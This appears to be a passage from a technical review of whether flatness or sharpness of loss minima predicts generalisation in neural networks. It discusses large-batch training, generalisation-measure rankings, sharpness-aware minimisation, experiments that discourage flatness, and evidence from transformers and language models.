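| Network | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
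| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large batch gave a much sharper minimum and a less accurate network. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp regions. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose quickly only within a small subspace, with perhaps 5 per cent of the dimensions.

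But batch size also affects how many updates the network gets. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data gives about 195 updates with batches of 256 and ten with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry traced the lost accuracy to the smaller number of updates in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), and could recover all of it by adjusting that number. The survey also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images after raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and warming it up gradually.

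Some of Keskar and colleagues' own results also count against sharpness as the cause of poor generalisation. They tried several remedies for large-batch training, including data augmentation and adversarial training. These recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

### Ranking many measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested flatness against its rivals on a much larger scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures, as *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) recounts. The networks differed in training settings such as batch size and in width and depth. For each measure, they asked how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap, using Kendall's coefficient:

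$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect measure scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0. As a small example, we can rank the six networks in the batch-size table by how many times sharper the large batch made them, and by how much accuracy they lost. The two rankings agree on 6 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 9, so $\tau = -0.2$. The large batch increased sharpness and reduced accuracy in every network, but networks with larger relative increases in sharpness did not tend to lose more accuracy.

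A single coefficient over all the networks can also be misleading. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the example of a measure that ranks networks perfectly when only the learning rate varies but randomly when only the batch size varies. Its coefficient over all the networks could still be high. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated the coefficient while varying one hyperparameter at a time, and averaged the results. *Intraclass clustering* (2021), which adopts this method, describes sharpness as the most promising family of measures in Jiang and colleagues' study.

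In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues criticised the protocol because an average can hide failures, and argued for testing whether a measure holds up across different groups of networks. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied their test, which gives each measure an error between 0 and 1 for each comparison of two groups. Many measures failed completely, with an error of 1, on at least one comparison. Flatness measures were among the most robust, and those that scale the perturbation to the size of the weights had the best overall correlation.

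### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

These positive results came mostly from convolutional networks on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the same relation in larger and more recent networks. They kept the architecture and training images fixed in each comparison. They used adaptive sharpness, which is unaffected by rescaling, with and without a correction for confidence. In the table, CLIP is a model pretrained on captioned images, and BERT is a language model.

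| Networks | What varied | Link between sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate in a final stage | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | No useful prediction |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on a reasoning task | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
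| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixup | 0.30 and −0.36 overall, strongly positive within groups |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive link, −0.68 without the confidence correction |

Mixup trains networks on blends of two images. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error, so failure to fit the training data does not explain the weak correlations they found between sharpness and generalisation.

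Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. A high learning rate gives flatter minima, which can help a network trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, however, it also moves the model further from its pretrained starting point and damages the features learned in pretraining. This may be why the flatter CLIP models did consistently worse on altered versions of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches.

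Different measures of sharpness can also favour different functions. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbation, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest one. Of two solutions with coefficients $(2, 0)$ and $(1.2, 1.2)$, the first is flatter on average (2 against 2.4) and the second is flatter in the worst case (1.2 against 2). Average-case sharpness is the better guide to generalisation if the true function uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better if it uses many inputs about equally.

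### How pooled and within-group correlations can disagree

The ResNet-18 result, with a strong positive correlation within groups and a weak or negative one overall, is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 20, 21 and 22 per cent, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 10, 11 and 12 per cent. The flatter network has the lower error in all 6 pairs within a group but the higher error in all 9 pairs across groups, so the pooled coefficient is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

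The effect can be stronger when there are more groups. The CIFAR-10 networks form four groups, one for each combination of training with or without augmentation and with or without mixup. If the groups are large and equal in size, only a quarter of all pairs of networks fall within a group, so flatness could rank the networks perfectly inside every group while the pooled coefficient was as low as −0.5.

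The within-group correlation is useful for choosing a learning rate under a fixed augmentation scheme, and the pooled correlation is useful for comparing networks from different training schemes. Neither correlation by itself shows that sharpness affects test error. Even within a group, the learning rate may affect sharpness and test error separately.

### SAM's gains and their cause

Sharpness-aware minimisation is the best-known attempt to use flatness during training, and it reliably improves image classifiers. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and their own variant, Eigen-SAM, in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. All three methods used the same augmentation, a batch size of 256 and 200 passes through the data. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

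| Network | Dataset | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |

On Fashion-MNIST and on house numbers, SAM's gains were between 0.2 and 0.6 points. SAM computes two gradients per step, so it used about twice as much computation as SGD in these runs, but this probably doesn't explain the gains. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, they gave SGD twice as many steps, and SAM still did better on CIFAR-100, with 89.5 per cent against 88.6.

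It is less clear that SAM works by reducing sharpness. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $H$ the Hessian and $\epsilon = g/\|g\|$ the direction in which SAM moves before it computes its update. Expanding that update gives

$$\nabla L(w + \rho\epsilon) \approx \nabla L + \rho\,\nabla\|g\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(\epsilon^\top H \epsilon\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ held fixed in the last term. The second term reduces the length of the gradient, and the third reduces the curvature along $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ points along the sharpest direction, the third term reduces the largest eigenvalue. Luo and colleagues measured the angle in a six-layer convolutional network and found that the two directions were poorly aligned throughout training. SAM did not reduce the largest eigenvalue efficiently.

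They also tested the terms separately with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A method that steps down the gradient before computing the update, rather than up as SAM does, reverses the second term but keeps the third, the curvature term. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, slightly below SGD. A direct penalty on the gradient's length, which keeps only the second term, reached 95.0 per cent, and SAM reached 95.5 per cent. So the curvature term isn't enough to produce the gain, although the reversed method is an imperfect test because it also favours long gradients, which could cancel any benefit from lower curvature.

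Eigen-SAM provides better evidence that flattening helps. Every 100 steps, it estimates the sharpest direction and adds a small component along it to SAM's perturbation. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the final network's largest eigenvalue and trace were both smaller than with SAM, and its accuracy was 0.9 points higher. The added component lengthened the perturbation by at most 2 per cent, so the gain is unlikely to come from a larger perturbation. The gain was measured at the strength with the highest accuracy, so choosing the best setting may account for part of it. Dauphin and colleagues' experiments also suggest that flattening helps, since a Gauss-Newton penalty that reduced curvature directly improved ImageNet accuracy.

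### Discouraging flatness

Another way to test for a causal link is to push networks away from flat solutions and see whether they generalise worse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, using relative flatness, a measure that is low for flat solutions.

The first experiment examined grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. A two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with half of the examples held back. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply at about the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's features gather tightly around one point per class, had already begun during memorisation.

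To find out which of the two mattered, Han and colleagues changed the training loss. When they rewarded a ResNet-18 for spreading out its features on CIFAR-10, the clustering disappeared but accuracy did not change. When they instead rewarded high relative flatness, accuracy fell:

- On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent while the reward was in place throughout training, compared with about 78 per cent without it.
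- A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached about 38 per cent with the reward and about 43 per cent without it.
- When they removed the reward partway through, accuracy recovered to the normal level, much as in grokking. On CIFAR-10 the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, but their intervention changes more than flatness. They rewarded the upper bound that Opazo examined, $\|W\|_F^2\, \|\phi\|^2\, (1 - \|p\|^2)$, where $\phi$ is the last layer's features. The last factor is largest when the network gives every class the same probability, so the reward conflicts with cross-entropy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. On CIFAR-10, they kept $\|\phi\|$ at 1 and $\|W\|_F$ at no more than 50, which with ten classes limits the bound to $2{,}500 \times 0.9 = 2{,}250$. If they computed the reported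 value of 2,210 in the same way, it was 98 per cent of the maximum, and the network's predictions were almost as uncertain as they could be. The reward used softened probabilities, though, so the actual predictions may have been more confident. The network was probably not at a sharp minimum of the cross-entropy, because it had not finished fitting the data with any confidence.

The recovery is also hard to attribute to removing the reward alone, because Han and colleagues stopped normalising the features at the same time and applied standard regularisation to help the network recover. They checked that the normalisation and the weight limit had no effect on ordinary training. Opazo showed that training can raise the bound without changing the network's predictions, so the bound's value is a poor measure of what the intervention did.

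The link from neural collapse to flatness also depends on confidence. Han and colleagues prove that, once the features have collapsed, relative flatness is at most about

$$\lambda^2 k^3 M^4 e^{-\lambda M^2 k/(k-1)}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $M$ the distance of each class's features from the overall average, and $\lambda$ the scale of the last layer. With ten classes and $M = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 reduces this limit from 1.5 to 0.00009. The predicted classes stay the same.

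Han and colleagues also report that discouraging flatness harms generalisation, but encouraging it does not help much. They suggest that SGD already finds flat enough solutions. If so, flatness would be useful for diagnosing when something has gone wrong, but of limited use as a training target.

### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether the usual ways of improving generalisation also flatten minima. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes), with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. They ran each setting ten times, using the same ten pairs of initial weights and data order across settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the regulariser better than most studies of sharpness do.

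The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported generalisation gap.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unregularised | 72.0 | 100 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 100 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 100 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 100 | 0.13 | 89 |
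| Augmentation | 88.6 | 99.0 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 97.7 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest network was the least accurate. The sharper ones were also generally better calibrated and more accurate on corrupted images. ResNet-18 showed much the same pattern on CIFAR-100, except that weight decay made the minimum sharper but slightly reduced accuracy.

SAM's radius had a similar effect. As it rose from 0.05 to 0.25, test accuracy increased from 79.4 to 83.5 per cent and relative flatness from 75 to 4,876. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 62.9 per cent. At 0.0025, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularised one, so higher accuracy did not always come with greater sharpness.

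Confidence could explain much of this pattern. Relative flatness rose most in the networks that had not fitted every training image; at a radius of 0.25, training accuracy was only about 93 per cent. Even when a network fits every image, tiny changes in confidence can change relative flatness substantially. The unregularised network had a training loss of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.9999 for the right class. If SAM reduced that probability to 0.9998, relative flatness would roughly double, all else being equal, which is close to the measured increase from 35 to 75. A network that is slightly less confident about its training images could easily be the better one.

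Mason-Williams and colleagues propose instead that sharpness reflects how complicated the learned function has to be. Their evidence comes from a toy problem in which a small network has to separate 100 points on two concentric circles. They moved the inner circle outwards in steps until its radius was 0.9 times that of the outer one, and trained 100 networks at each step. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness rose as the gap between the circles narrowed.

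The margin argument explains why this should happen. To change its prediction over a shorter distance, a network must either respond more steeply to its inputs or be less confident near the boundary. Both tend to increase these measures. The test therefore shows that sharpness depends on the task and that a sharper minimum need not mean memorisation. But each gap produces a different dataset with its own loss, so we can't use the test to determine whether the flatter of two solutions to the same problem is better.

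For comparison, Mason-Williams and colleagues also assigned random labels to some of the points. The resulting networks generalised worse and were much sharper, with relative flatness orders of magnitude higher than in the narrow-gap runs. A similar test on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. With entirely random labels, the Fisher–Rao norm rose about 9,000-fold, but relative flatness rose by only 40 per cent. The researchers computed both measures on the true labels, which these networks had not learned, so the networks were not at a minimum of the loss on those labels. The Fisher–Rao formula they used includes the gradient of that loss, while last-layer curvature does not depend on the labels.

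The results for VGG-19 on TinyImageNet are exceptions to the main pattern. Augmentation gave sharper and less accurate networks, probably because they had not trained for long enough. SAM raised accuracy from 60.4 to 63.8 per cent. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the SAM networks as flatter than the baseline, but the sharpness averages they report are slightly higher, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

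### More data, smaller basins

The amount of training data affects accuracy much more than most regularisers do. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) asked whether more data also leads to flatter minima. They measured the volume of the region around a solution where the training loss stays below 0.1. They estimated this volume by following 500 random rays from the solution, scaled to the size of the network's weights, and recording how far each went before the loss reached 0.1.

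They then compared networks trained on different amounts of data, using the small dataset's loss for every network. A simple network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 per cent. Both fit the 60 images, but the less accurate network had the larger volume around it. The same happened on CIFAR-10. So for a small dataset there are sharper solutions that generalise far better than the flat ones, but training on that dataset doesn't find them.

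Sharper minima still usually generalise worse. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images instead of correct ones, the volume shrank more and accuracy fell. With the amount of data fixed, smaller batches and SAM both gave larger volumes and better accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness helps to choose among the solutions an optimiser is likely to reach, but that extra data improves a network in a different way.

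This is compatible with the PAC-Bayes bound, because the bound depends on the number of training examples, $n$. With everything else fixed, the trace can grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$ without making the bound worse, so a thousand times more data allows a trace about 32 times larger. In Fan and colleagues' MNIST networks, the longest distance along any ray fell in proportion to $n^{-0.18}$. A thousandfold increase in data therefore reduced it to about 28 per cent of its former length, which corresponds to about 13 times the curvature if the loss is roughly quadratic. The bound allows this increase, provided the weights do not also move much further from their starting point.

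### Language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues, BERT models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another had almost the same accuracy on that task, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. Their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent on one set of trick questions, where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, but sharpness did not predict these differences either.

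Taleghani and colleagues cite work showing that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, and that flatness tracks this performance better than the loss does. Comparing models with the same loss is useful because it controls for the most obvious alternative explanation, that differences in loss cause the differences in performance.

The two opposing studies of regularisation each include a language experiment. Han and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, two small pretrained models, to rate the sentiment of sentences. Rewarding sharpness again delayed generalisation until they removed the reward. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a four-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture to guess a person's country from their name:

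| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unregularised | 87.6 | 14 |
| SAM | 87.4 | 188 |
| Augmentation | 88.8 | 218 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 87.1 | 1,080 |

SAM made the model about 13 times sharper without making it more accurate, and augmentation improved accuracy by about one point. Sharpness had almost no relation to accuracy in this experiment. The model classified short strings of letters, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to generate text.

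### Which results conflict

Fan and colleagues found that SAM leads to larger low-loss regions, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it usually leads to sharper minima. Both can be right, because Fan and colleagues measured how far the weights can move before the loss reaches a threshold, and Mason-Williams and colleagues measured mostly what happens very close to the solution. For example, two networks might classify the same training example into one of two classes. The more confident network has a score gap of 10 between the classes, and the less confident one has a gap of 4. As the weights move in one direction, the first gap shrinks by 10 per unit and the second by 2.

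| Network | Curvature of the loss at the solution | Distance until the loss reaches 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.0045 | 0.77 |
| Less confident | 0.071 | 0.87 |

The less confident network is about 16 times as sharp at the solution but can move further before its loss becomes large.

The same effect might explain a disagreement about grokking. Han and colleagues saw relative flatness, which is lower for flatter solutions, fall as their transformer began to generalise. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic and saw the volume around the solution shrink steadily as test accuracy rose, which indicates a sharper solution. Curvature and volume could both fall if the networks became more confident while their scores became more sensitive to the weights. The experiments also differed in architecture, and Han and colleagues measured only one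 layer, so settling the disagreement would require measuring both quantities in the same run.

The claim that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation conflicts with the later results. On CIFAR-10, the network that Han and colleagues pushed away from flatness had a relative flatness value of 2,210 before they removed the reward. Mason-Williams and colleagues' augmented ResNet-18 had a higher value, 2,903, and a test accuracy of 88.6 per cent. Rescaling whole layers cannot explain this, because it does not change relative flatness. The use of an upper bound cannot explain it either, because the exact value for Han and colleagues' network can only be lower than 2,210. A high value therefore does not prevent good generalisation, and the harm in Han and colleagues' experiment probably came from the way they raised the value.

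The early results on convolutional networks also conflict with those on vision transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong positive correlation for transformers on CIFAR-10, even though the networks had fitted their training data and the measure was unaffected by rescaling. Correcting for confidence and comparing only networks with the same augmentation and mixup did not reveal one either. Flatness may therefore be a useful guide for some architectures and not for others.
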